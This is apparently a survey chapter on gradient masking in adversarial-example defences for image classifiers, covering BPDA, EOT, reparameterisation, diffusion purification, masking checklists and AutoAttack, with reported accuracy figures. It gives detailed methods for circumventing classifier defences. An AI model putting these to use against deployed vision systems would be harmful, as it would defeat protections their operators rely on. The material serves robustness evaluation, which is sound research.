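The general form of BPDA replaces any layer $f^i$ with a differentiable approximation, again only on the backward pass. The resulting gradient is not exact for either the original network or the modified one, but Athalye and colleagues found that the errors average out over many steps. The attack often needs more steps than it would with an exact gradient. Using the approximation on both passes worked far worse against one defence and not at all against another.

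One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. But each entry is a step function of the pixel, so the encoding also shattered the gradient. The designers built an attack for these discrete inputs, and the encoded network kept 50% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with a ramp in place of each step, $\min(\max(x - k/l, 0), 1)$ for the $k$-th of $l$ entries. Their attack reduced accuracy to 1% at a limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

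*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) presented the lack of a gradient as an advantage. Guo and colleagues tried five transformations on ImageNet photographs. The simpler ones included JPEG compression and reducing each colour value to 3 bits. The two most promising were image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images, and total variance minimisation, which drops random pixels and reconstructs the simplest image consistent with the rest. Guo and colleagues attributed the strength of these two to their "non-differentiable nature" and "inherent randomness". Their experiments covered attackers who knew the classifier's weights but not the defence, and attackers who knew neither. They argued, but did not test, that the system would also be difficult to attack for someone who knew the transformation.

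BPDA with the identity function was enough to defeat JPEG compression and bit reduction. Against quilting and total variance minimisation, Athalye and colleagues also had to average over the randomness. The strongest defence's accuracy fell from over 60% to 0% at the smallest perturbation Guo and colleagues had considered. Quilting might be more robust against an attacker who does not know exactly how the defender implements it.

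Gradients can shatter even when every operation is differentiable. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is a score computed from an image's distances to its nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images. Its proposers used it to characterise and detect adversarial examples and did not intend it as a defence. The distances have derivatives, but these describe only the current neighbours, which change as the image moves, so gradient descent on the score failed. Athalye and colleagues instead ignored the detector and made examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. At a perturbation limit of 0.015, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the examples as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

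### Stochastic gradients

A randomised defence applies a slightly different function each time it runs. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each ImageNet picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame of zeros. A white-box attacker knows the 12,528 possible patterns but not which one the defence will draw.

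Attacking a single random draw can fail because the perturbation fits only that draw. Xie and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's logit-based attack against Inception v3 with one fixed pattern. The network's accuracy fell to 1.1% with that pattern but was 97.4% on the same images with random patterns.

Drawing a new pattern at every step avoids this overfitting but makes each gradient noisy. Suppose that a pixel's gradient is normally distributed across patterns, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A step that uses only the sign of a single sample then moves the pixel in the wrong direction 46% of the time. Averaging 100 samples reduces this to 16%, and averaging 400 reduces it to 2%.

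Expectation over Transformation (EOT) takes this average deliberately. The attacker's new objective is the expected loss over the transformation $t$, which the defence draws from a distribution $T$:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \big[ L(t(x + \delta), y; \theta) \big].$$

In this defence the distribution $T$ does not depend on the image, so the gradient of the expectation equals the expectation of the gradient, and a sample of $k$ transformations gives an estimate of it:

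$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \big[ L(t(x), y; \theta) \big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \big[ \nabla_x L(t(x), y; \theta) \big] \approx \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(t_j(x), y; \theta).$$

At each step, the attacker draws $k$ new transformations, backpropagates through each transformation and the classifier, and averages the results.

Xie and colleagues dismissed an attack on all 12,528 patterns at once as "computationally impossible". Their strongest alternative attacked 21 fixed patterns together and left Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues concluded that this attack had overfitted to the 21 patterns. They used EOT, which needs only a fresh sample of patterns at each step, and reduced accuracy to 0.0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image in all ten of ten runs.

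*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) introduced stochastic activation pruning (SAP), which randomly sets some of each layer's outputs to zero. It keeps large outputs more often than small ones and scales up those it keeps. Its designers had tested it against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten random samples at each. They also had to fix divisions by near-zero numbers that made the gradient explode. They reported that their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

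That result came from attacking a weakened copy of SAP. Dhillon, who helped design SAP, and Carlini, who helped attack it, explained the error in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). Carlini's re-implementation had left out a step in which SAP averages its output over many runs. To keep accuracy on clean images at about 83% without that step, Carlini had doubled the number of draws that decide which activations SAP keeps, so the copy pruned less than it should have. Against a correct version that averaged 100 runs, the attack produced the targeted wrong label less than half of the time, even after more than 10,000 steps.

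Adversarial examples computed on the undefended network did better, succeeding 70% of the time. This suggested repairing the attack with BPDA, so Dhillon and Carlini kept the pruning on the forward pass and removed it from the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The original conclusion that SAP is not robust was therefore correct, even though the first evidence for it was flawed. They also cautioned that BPDA applies an incorrect gradient and that careless use of it often weakens an attack.

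### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences clean an image by running a network many times, each time on its previous output. The chain rule then multiplies one derivative per run. If each of 100 runs contributes a factor of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and if each contributes 1.1, it is about 14,000. The gradient has an exact formula in both cases, but it helps an attacker little.

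*PixelDefend* (2017) described a defence of this kind for CIFAR-10. A generative model estimates how probable each pixel value is given the earlier ones, and the defence moves the pixels one at a time towards more probable values. Its designers tried to attack the entire process, but the gradient vanished and the attack returned the original images unchanged. The attack also took about ten hours for 100 images. They treated both results as evidence that adversarial examples for PixelDefend were hard to find. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid the long computation, and their attack reduced accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

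Reparameterisation removes the long computation by changing the variable that the attacker searches over. Let $g$ be the cleaning procedure. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the procedure leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. Writing the image as $x = h(z)$ then gives

$$f(g(x)) = f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)).$$

The procedure $g$ has disappeared from the formula, and the gradient with respect to $z$ passes only through $h$ and the classifier.

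Defense-GAN, a defence for MNIST digits, shows how an attacker might find such a function. It has a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into a realistic digit. To classify an image $x$, it searches for the generator output closest to $x$ and classifies that output instead. An image that the generator produced is already its own closest match, so $G$ can serve as $h$. The attacker solves

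$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier gives a wrong label and $c$ balances the two terms. Athalye and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image this way, with an average distortion 1.46 times as large as an undefended classifier required.

But these examples defeat only a Defense-GAN that always finds the generated image closest to its input. The actual defence searches by gradient descent, which often stops short of the closest match and changes the adversarial image enough to make it harmless. Athalye and colleagues switched to BPDA, which still left the defence with 55% accuracy, and Carlini presented the remaining gap as an open challenge.

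In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017, revised 2019), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues answered the challenge by combining reparameterisation with EOT. They searched over $z$ for an image near the original that remained misclassified, on average, after random noise of a fixed size was added. Such an image is more likely to stay misclassified when Defense-GAN's own search is imperfect. Under the same distortion limit, Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 3%, or to 5% with its designers' recommended settings. The 55% accuracy measured in 2018 therefore reflected the limits of that year's attack.

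### The ICLR 2018 case study

ICLR 2018 accepted 13 papers on defences. Athalye and colleagues studied the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The papers they left out included two with provable guarantees and Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues' paper on ensemble adversarial training, which claimed only black-box security. Athalye's team first reproduced the original claims with the original attacks, so that any difference in the final figures would come from the new attack.

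The table shows each defence without additional adversarial training. Limits apply to the $\ell_\infty$ distance unless marked $\ell_2$, which here means the root-mean-square change per pixel.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset and limit | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| LID | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | None (a detector) | 5% |
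| Input transformations | Shattered and stochastic | ImageNet, 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | Over 60% | 0% |
| SAP | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 51% (at 0.016) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 96% | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
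| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues counted the first six as completely circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly circumvented. The ImageNet results came from 1,000 images, and each attack there had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing just any error.

Stronger attacks did not push the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network below what they had claimed. The attacks still succeeded on about half of the images, so the network's gradients were useful. The design adds no rounding, random step or long loop to the classifier. Training also used PGD, an attack much like those in the later evaluation, so a network that could resist only a weak attack would still have had a high training loss. Mądry and colleagues had also run the checks for masking that Athalye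 and colleagues later recommended. However, researchers had found the method difficult to use on ImageNet, and training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks gave limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

The robustness claim for cascade adversarial training held up, but it was much weaker. The method trains one network, makes adversarial examples on it with a multi-step attack, and adds them to the training data of a second network. The rest of the second network's adversarial training uses one-step examples, which take less computation to make. Its designers tested it with a strong attack and reported 16% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.015. The adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues gave over 70% at the same limit.

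The table shows results for each defence without adversarial training, but the designers of thermometer encoding, the input transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend had all proposed combining their defence with it. For thermometer encoding, the combination had a claimed accuracy of 80%, which BPDA reduced to 30%. That is worse than the 47% from adversarial training alone, probably because the designers had trained the encoded network against their own weaker attack. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness. Athalye and colleagues did not report combined figures for the input transformations or random resizing. Xie and colleagues had claimed 86.1% accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack for random resizing with an adversarially trained network, and the attack that produced the 0% in the table did not directly test that claim.

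They also rejected the computing time an attack needs as evidence of security. If an attacker needs ten seconds to defeat one defence and one second to defeat another, the first is not more robust. This applies to both the ten-hour attack on PixelDefend and the supposedly impossible attack on 12,528 patterns, since an approximation that needed less computation worked in each case.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

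Defences with masked gradients continued to appear after 2018. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined one that combined several separately trained classifiers and reported nearly 40% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.5. That limit allows an attacker to turn every image into the same grey square. A numerically unstable calculation in the code probably caused the inflated accuracy.

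A more persuasive case came from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). Its defence makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and passes all the copies through one network together. It then reads class scores from several layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores. The final score for a class is the third-highest of its remaining values, so one or two layers that an attacker has fooled should not decide the result.

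The reported accuracy under attack was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. There was also some evidence that an attack could make progress by following the defence's gradients. When an attacker started from a blank image and followed the gradient towards the label "cat" without any limit, the result had cat-like features, as often happens with robust models.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, nevertheless found severe gradient masking. They plotted the loss around an image and saw many sharp spikes. When they fixed the randomness, the surface became much smoother but still had a local minimum where an attack could stall. CrossMax also hindered gradient-based attacks. Its output for a class depends on only a few of the layers' scores, and which scores matter can change with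 the image, which may explain why following the gradient worked poorly.

They trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 test images at a limit of 8/255, repeating each measurement ten times because of the randomness. To get around CrossMax, they attacked a version of the model that averaged the layers' scores, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. Unlike BPDA, this method also changes the forward pass.

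| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the averaging version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more samples and a logit-based loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a similar one using APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues broke the defence without needing a new idea. Avoiding CrossMax produced a large drop on both datasets, and using known techniques more thoroughly accounted for most of the rest. They concluded that recognisable shapes in a model's gradients do not reliably indicate robustness, and pointed to an older defence, ME-Net, that also had interpretable gradients but low robustness. Their results cover the models that the official code produces. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported slightly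 higher figures for unreleased models that were larger and trained for longer, some of them adversarially.

The first version of this re-evaluation allowed perturbations ten times the permitted size. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured the limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Fort found the bug, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version. To avoid repeating the error, the team saved the final adversarial images to disk and checked them with a separate program that used the original image and the original defence.

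### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purification is a more recent version of the idea behind PixelDefend. A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure, the best-known defence of this type, first adds random noise to the input:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \alpha}\, \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise and a smaller $\alpha$ means more of it. The noise should drown out an adversarial perturbation. The model then removes the noise step by step, and a classifier labels the result. An attacker therefore faces both a random defence and a very long computation.

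The length of the purification process made testing difficult, because backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every step, and storing them for dozens of network evaluations takes too much memory. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. Many other teams used BPDA and skipped the purification on the backward pass. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned both practices and noted that the adjoint method depends on the quality of the numerical solver. It also introduced a "surrogate" approximation intended to follow the real process more closely.

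Checkpointing can in principle give an exact gradient. The program stores only the image between steps and recomputes everything else when the backward pass needs it, which takes more time but less memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) computed gradients with almost constant memory and presented the first effective attack on these defences. *ADBM* (2024) found that evaluations of DiffPure were still inadequate. In its own tests, adding more noise raised DiffPure's accuracy under attack from 42.16% to 49.02% and lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92.38% to 87.89%.

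Most testers scored a randomised defence by running the purification once on the final adversarial image. If the defence mislabels an image in 10% of purifications, a single run will count it as robust on that image 90% of the time, but ten independent runs will all label the image correctly only about 35% of the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, pointed out that single runs understate the danger from attackers who can resubmit an image. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combined checkpointing with EOT and PGD, purified each final image 20 times, and counted any error as a success for the attacker.

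Kassis, Hengartner and Yu reported faults in all the earlier checkpointing code they examined (*DiffBreak*, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025). Several programs averaged too few random samples, so their gradients were noisy. Some probably also had a rounding error that made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. In guided defences, which use the original image to steer the denoising, the code ignored the part of the gradient that passes through the guidance. If the guidance depends on the random noise, the backward pass must also reuse the same noise as the forward pass. The DiffHammer code also implemented the surrogate method incorrectly.

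Kassis and colleagues repeated the 20-purification test with corrected gradients and measured 30.86% accuracy for DiffPure, about 25 percentage points below the earlier result. They then compared methods on 256 CIFAR-10 images, purifying each image ten times. The table's "all ten" score counts an image as robust only if every purification leads to the correct label, while "majority" uses the most common label. GDMP is a guided defence, and "earlier full gradient" refers to the results reported for DiffHammer's code.

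| Defence | Gradient used by the attack | All ten correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | Earlier full gradient | 36.91% | Not reported |
| DiffPure | Corrected full gradient | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | Earlier full gradient | 31.05% | Not reported |
| GDMP | Corrected full gradient | 7.03% | 16.8% |

The earlier full-gradient results came from PGD and the corrected ones from AutoAttack, so the gradient doesn't account for all of the difference between them. The comparison with BPDA is more direct. Under majority voting, DiffPure's accuracy was almost twice as high against BPDA as against the corrected gradient. BPDA had defeated PixelDefend, but it made DiffPure look stronger because the identity function ignores how the denoising responds to the input. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attacker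 should exploit this response, since the diffusion model is itself a network that small changes can mislead.

Missing gradients had their largest effect on MimicDiffusion, which generates its cleaned image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so the input affects the loss only through that guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker must differentiate it a second time. Common software disables this by default, which has an effect that resembles a stop-gradient. The original evaluation reported 92.67% accuracy. When the attack differentiated through the guidance, Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% accuracy if all 128 purifications had to be correct and 25.78% under majority voting. The majority-vote figure is the fairer comparison with the original claim, because a single unlucky draw among the 128 can make an image fail the stricter test.

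With majority voting, the defences kept some robustness even against attacks that used correct gradients, so they designed another attack that changes neighbouring pixels together. Random noise hides these smooth, low-frequency changes less well than changes to individual pixels. With 128 random samples per gradient on CIFAR-10, the attack left DiffPure and GDMP with at most 3.13% accuracy under majority voting. The attack limits a measure of visible difference instead of the $\ell_\infty$ distance, so these results don't show how the defences perform within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 8/255.

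Later evaluations have applied these lessons unevenly. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) proposed a defence with an additional smoothing stage that clips gradients. Its white-box test computed gradients through the diffusion stage but not the smoothing stage. The test also included BPDA, but a high robustness score could still reflect a poor approximation of the smoothing stage.

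*TARO* (2026) tested against the low-frequency attack and confirmed that a version of DiffPure fell to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, while its own purifier remained substantially more robust. The test used 64 images, with results averaged over three trials. Each gradient was estimated from 20 random samples, far fewer than the 128 that Kassis and colleagues used on the same dataset, so a less noisy attack might still lower the purifier's result.

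## Tests that reveal masked gradients, and their limits

An attack may fail to find an adversarial example even though one exists. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of this. A properly working attack should not produce any of them, so evaluators can use them to detect a faulty attack before anyone has built a better one.

### Five warning signs

One warning sign is accuracy that does not fall as the perturbation limit grows. Every perturbation allowed under a small limit $\epsilon_1$ is also allowed under a larger limit $\epsilon_2$. If $A^*$ is accuracy under the worst perturbation and $A$ is accuracy under the attack used, then

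$$A^*(\epsilon_2) \;\le\; A^*(\epsilon_1) \;\le\; A(\epsilon_1).$$

In the ballot experiments, one network's accuracy under attack rose from 16.8% at a perturbation limit of 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255, so the attack at the larger limit missed adversarial examples for at least 47.9% of the images. Accuracy that stays flat as the limit grows is weaker evidence of masked gradients, but Athalye and colleagues expected a much larger limit to give the attack a clearly higher success rate.

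An attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should succeed every time, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. If the success rate is below 100%, the problem is with the attack. A tester can run this check without knowing how the defence works.

Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones, since an attacker with full access can also do whatever an outsider does. A black-box attack can still win in a test, because the tester compares two particular attacks rather than the best of each kind. If it succeeds on images where PGD failed, those images have adversarial examples that PGD did not find by following the gradients. Transferred examples fooled the FGSM-trained network of Papernot, Jha and colleagues in this way.

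Iterative attacks should also succeed at least as often as one-step attacks. An iterative attack can adjust its direction after each step, so if FGSM succeeds more often than PGD, PGD is probably stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. This argument is less strict than the one about perturbation limits. PGD with small steps may never visit the point that FGSM reaches, and a badly chosen step size could make PGD do worse than FGSM even on a model with useful gradients.

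The remaining warning sign is that random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. The effects of random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out, so random search is normally a very weak attack. Athalye and colleagues suggested drawing at least 100,000 random points. If adversarial examples fill a fraction $q$ of the allowed region, $N$ random points all miss them with probability $(1-q)^N$. For $N = 100{,}000$ and $q = 0.003\%$, this probability is about 5%. A successful random search therefore suggests that adversarial examples are fairly common near the image, and a gradient-based attack that cannot find them is probably broken. If random search finds none, rarer ones may still exist.

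None of these signs identifies the cause of the failure. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a randomised classifier of handwritten digits whose accuracy fell below 50% after a few thousand random perturbations per image. The perturbations mattered little, because the classifier's own randomness made it mislabel even unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier mislabelled it.

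A comparison of attacks can also mislead if it measures something the attacks were not designed to change. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked an object detector built from spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses. Ten-step PGD reduced the detector's accuracy score by 92.0%, while APGD, a stronger attack with 100 steps, reduced it by only 89.4%. Kang and Baek noted that this resembled obfuscated gradients but argued that the gradients were informative. Their attack minimised the detector's total confidence, and by that standard APGD worked better, removing 89.0% of the detections compared with 29.0% for PGD. APGD's smaller effect on the accuracy score is therefore poor evidence of masking. One of their arguments, that transferred attacks had little effect, is also weak, because transfer often fails against models with useful gradients.

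### Why a clean checklist proves little

Suppose a model's true worst-case accuracy is 10%, but a tester measures 70% accuracy under FGSM, 55% under PGD, 80% under a transfer attack and 95% under random search. Accuracy under PGD falls to 30% when the perturbation limit doubles and to zero when there is no limit. None of the five warning signs appears, yet the PGD result overstates the model's robustness by 45 percentage points. The signs are inconsistencies between attack results, so they cannot reveal a fault that weakens every attack without changing the attacks' ranking.

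Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat it as a sufficient test. Their counterexample was Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns the strength of that noise during training. Its original evaluation had found none of the five signs.

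Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, some with the noise and some without. They then attacked the noisy networks with ordinary PGD and with PGD plus EOT, which averaged each gradient over 25 noise samples. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, at one noise setting and a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | PGD averaged over the noise |
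|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12% | 61.72% | 50.94% | Not applicable |
| With noise in the weights | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Noise seemed to add almost 10 percentage points of robustness under PGD, but averaging showed that the noisy network was less robust than the plain one. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks tested, including a different architecture trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The noise had weakened PGD, but PGD still did more damage than FGSM, so comparing the two attacks did not reveal the masking.

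Popovic and colleagues took the clean checklist results from the original evaluation and did not repeat all five checks on their own networks. Their counterexample is still convincing, because the averaged attack found adversarial examples that ordinary PGD had missed. They recommended adding EOT to the checklist, but warned that even this would not catch every case.

The checklist remains in use as supporting evidence. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) proposed A3, a small module that rescales a network's internal signals. Aware of the danger of masking, they replaced a non-differentiable selection step from earlier work with a differentiable one. In their checks, more PGD steps and larger perturbation limits reduced accuracy, and white-box attacks beat a black-box one. They took these results as evidence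 that A3 did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

On CIFAR-10, adding A3 to an adversarially trained 18-layer network raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 47.51% to 57.01%, a gain of 9.5 percentage points. Under AutoAttack, the gain was only 3.0 points, from 44.28% to 47.28%. PGD therefore exaggerated A3's benefit, whether because of masking or because PGD's loss works poorly on the modified network. The smaller gain is better evidence for A3 than passing the checklist. The formula for A3's mask includes random numbers, so if these remain active when the network classifies new images, averaging over them would be a useful further test.

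Some researchers have tried to replace the yes-or-no checklist with measurements. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticised checklists for revealing little about the shape of the loss or the extent of the masking, and proposed several graded metrics that need little computation. Such metrics also need careful interpretation. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD attacks on small clothing-image classifiers. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracy had similar loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients. The number of steps before the predicted label changed distinguished the networks better, but counting those steps is close to measuring robust accuracy itself.

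*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) proposed an automated screening tool and reported that it correctly identified masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. Because this figure covers only flagged configurations, the tool could still have missed many cases of masking. A tester needs to know how many it missed before trusting a clean result.

### AutoAttack

Researchers also responded to unreliable tests by standardising the attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed many inflated scores to PGD's fixed step size, its cross-entropy loss and evaluators' reliance on PGD alone. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings for every defence, so the results do not depend on how well a designer tunes the attacks. It counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail.

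Two of the four use APGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit, large enough to cross the whole allowed region. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss found has stopped improving. It then returns to the best point found so far. This guards against a step size that is too large to settle on a peak or too small to reach one.

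One APGD run maximises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), which protects the attack against enlarged logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, $z_w$ is the largest wrong logit, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. This is the loss that Mahmood and colleagues later adapted for ballots. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference, and multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both by 100, so the ratio stays the same. For logits of 2, 0 and $-2$, with the correct class first, the loss is $-0.5$. It is also $-0.5$ for 200, 0 and $-200$, where the cross-entropy gradient would round to zero.

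Carlini and Wagner's logit difference also avoids the softmax, but it still grows with the logits. Croce and Hein noted that extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient. On individual models, the logit difference was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Unlike PGD, it does not try to raise a loss within a fixed limit, so it can succeed where PGD stalls, but it still depends on the gradients of the logits. Square Attack makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring it closer to being misclassified, for up to 5,000 queries. Because it uses no gradients, it can expose defences that work only by making gradients useless to an attacker.

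The table shows why AutoAttack needs several kinds of attack. All four networks are CIFAR-10 classifiers, tested at a perturbation limit of about 8/255. Max-Mahalanobis training replaces the usual loss with the distance to a fixed centre for each class. k-Winners-Take-All keeps the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero.

| Measure | PGD adversarial training | Max-Mahalanobis training | k-Winners-Take-All | Network of Atzmon and colleagues |
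|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.14% | 93.52% | 79.28% | 81.30% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 89.48% | 39.99% | 79.67% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 44.28% | 0.00% | 32.34% | 41.16% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 0.00% | 79.28% | 40.73% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 35.82% | 20.44% | 47.99% |
| All four combined | 44.04% | 0.00% | 18.50% | 40.22% |
| Originally reported | 47.04% | 31.4% | 52.4% | 43.17% |

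A tester who used only the cross-entropy loss would have judged Max-Mahalanobis training nearly perfect, but an attack using the DLR loss succeeded on every image. Against k-Winners-Take-All, FAB found no adversarial examples. The gradient-free Square Attack did best, which is one of the five warning signs. Square Attack was weaker than the others against PGD adversarial training, as expected of a network with useful gradients. The network of Atzmon and colleagues had such large logits that almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, but its original evaluation was still close to correct.

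Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models with AutoAttack and found lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of an evaluation that had used 180 restarts of PGD. For randomised defences, they averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step and found lower accuracy than reported in all nine cases. Many published evaluations had therefore been too weak, and a fixed set of attacks could reveal this without adjustment.

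A fixed set of attacks can still miss most of a defence's weakness. AutoAttack left the *Ensemble everything everywhere* defence with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a tailored attack reduced that to about 11%. Talluri describes another failure, in which one part of a loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and pulls the attack in a poor direction. An attack designed for this problem beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, recommended it only as a minimal test for new defences.

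### Thirteen defences and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. In 2017 almost no proposed defence was tested with one. By 2020 nearly all were, but Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry still circumvented all thirteen recent defences they selected for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, using existing techniques. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own.

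k-Winners-Take-All was unusual because its designers meant to invalidate the gradient. When a small change to the image alters which outputs are largest, the network's prediction jumps. Tramèr's team plotted the loss and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for perturbations of less than 0.1%. A gradient described only the current stretch. They therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step, which reveals the slope over a wider area. This reduced an adversarially trained network from a claimed 50.0% accuracy to 0.16%.

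AutoAttack had left a network with the same defence at 18.50% accuracy. The two tests may have used different trained versions, since the claimed accuracies differ slightly, but the gap between their results is large enough to suggest that the fixed attacks missed much of the weakness.

The black-box comparison in the original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All could not rule out masking, because its only black-box attack was weak. That attack transferred adversarial examples from another network. The designers considered this the strongest black-box method, but Tramèr's team noted that transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time. White-box attacks can outperform them even when the gradients are poor.

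Designers can also misread a visible sign of masking. The defence that kept nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5 is an example. Its designers had argued that the steep fall in accuracy before that point was evidence against masking, but Tramèr's team concluded the opposite because accuracy never reached zero. After removing the unstable calculation and replacing the loss, the team reduced accuracy at a limit of 0.031 from a claimed 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong label separately, with five random starts for each, brought it below 5%.

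Some failures had little to do with gradients. One defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the input and checking whether the scores changed unusually. This easily detects images from ordinary attacks. PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident, while attacks that seek the smallest perturbation stop so close to the boundary between labels that noise changes the predicted label. The designers combined PGD with EOT, which makes an image more resistant to noise but does not reduce the excessive confidence, and claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

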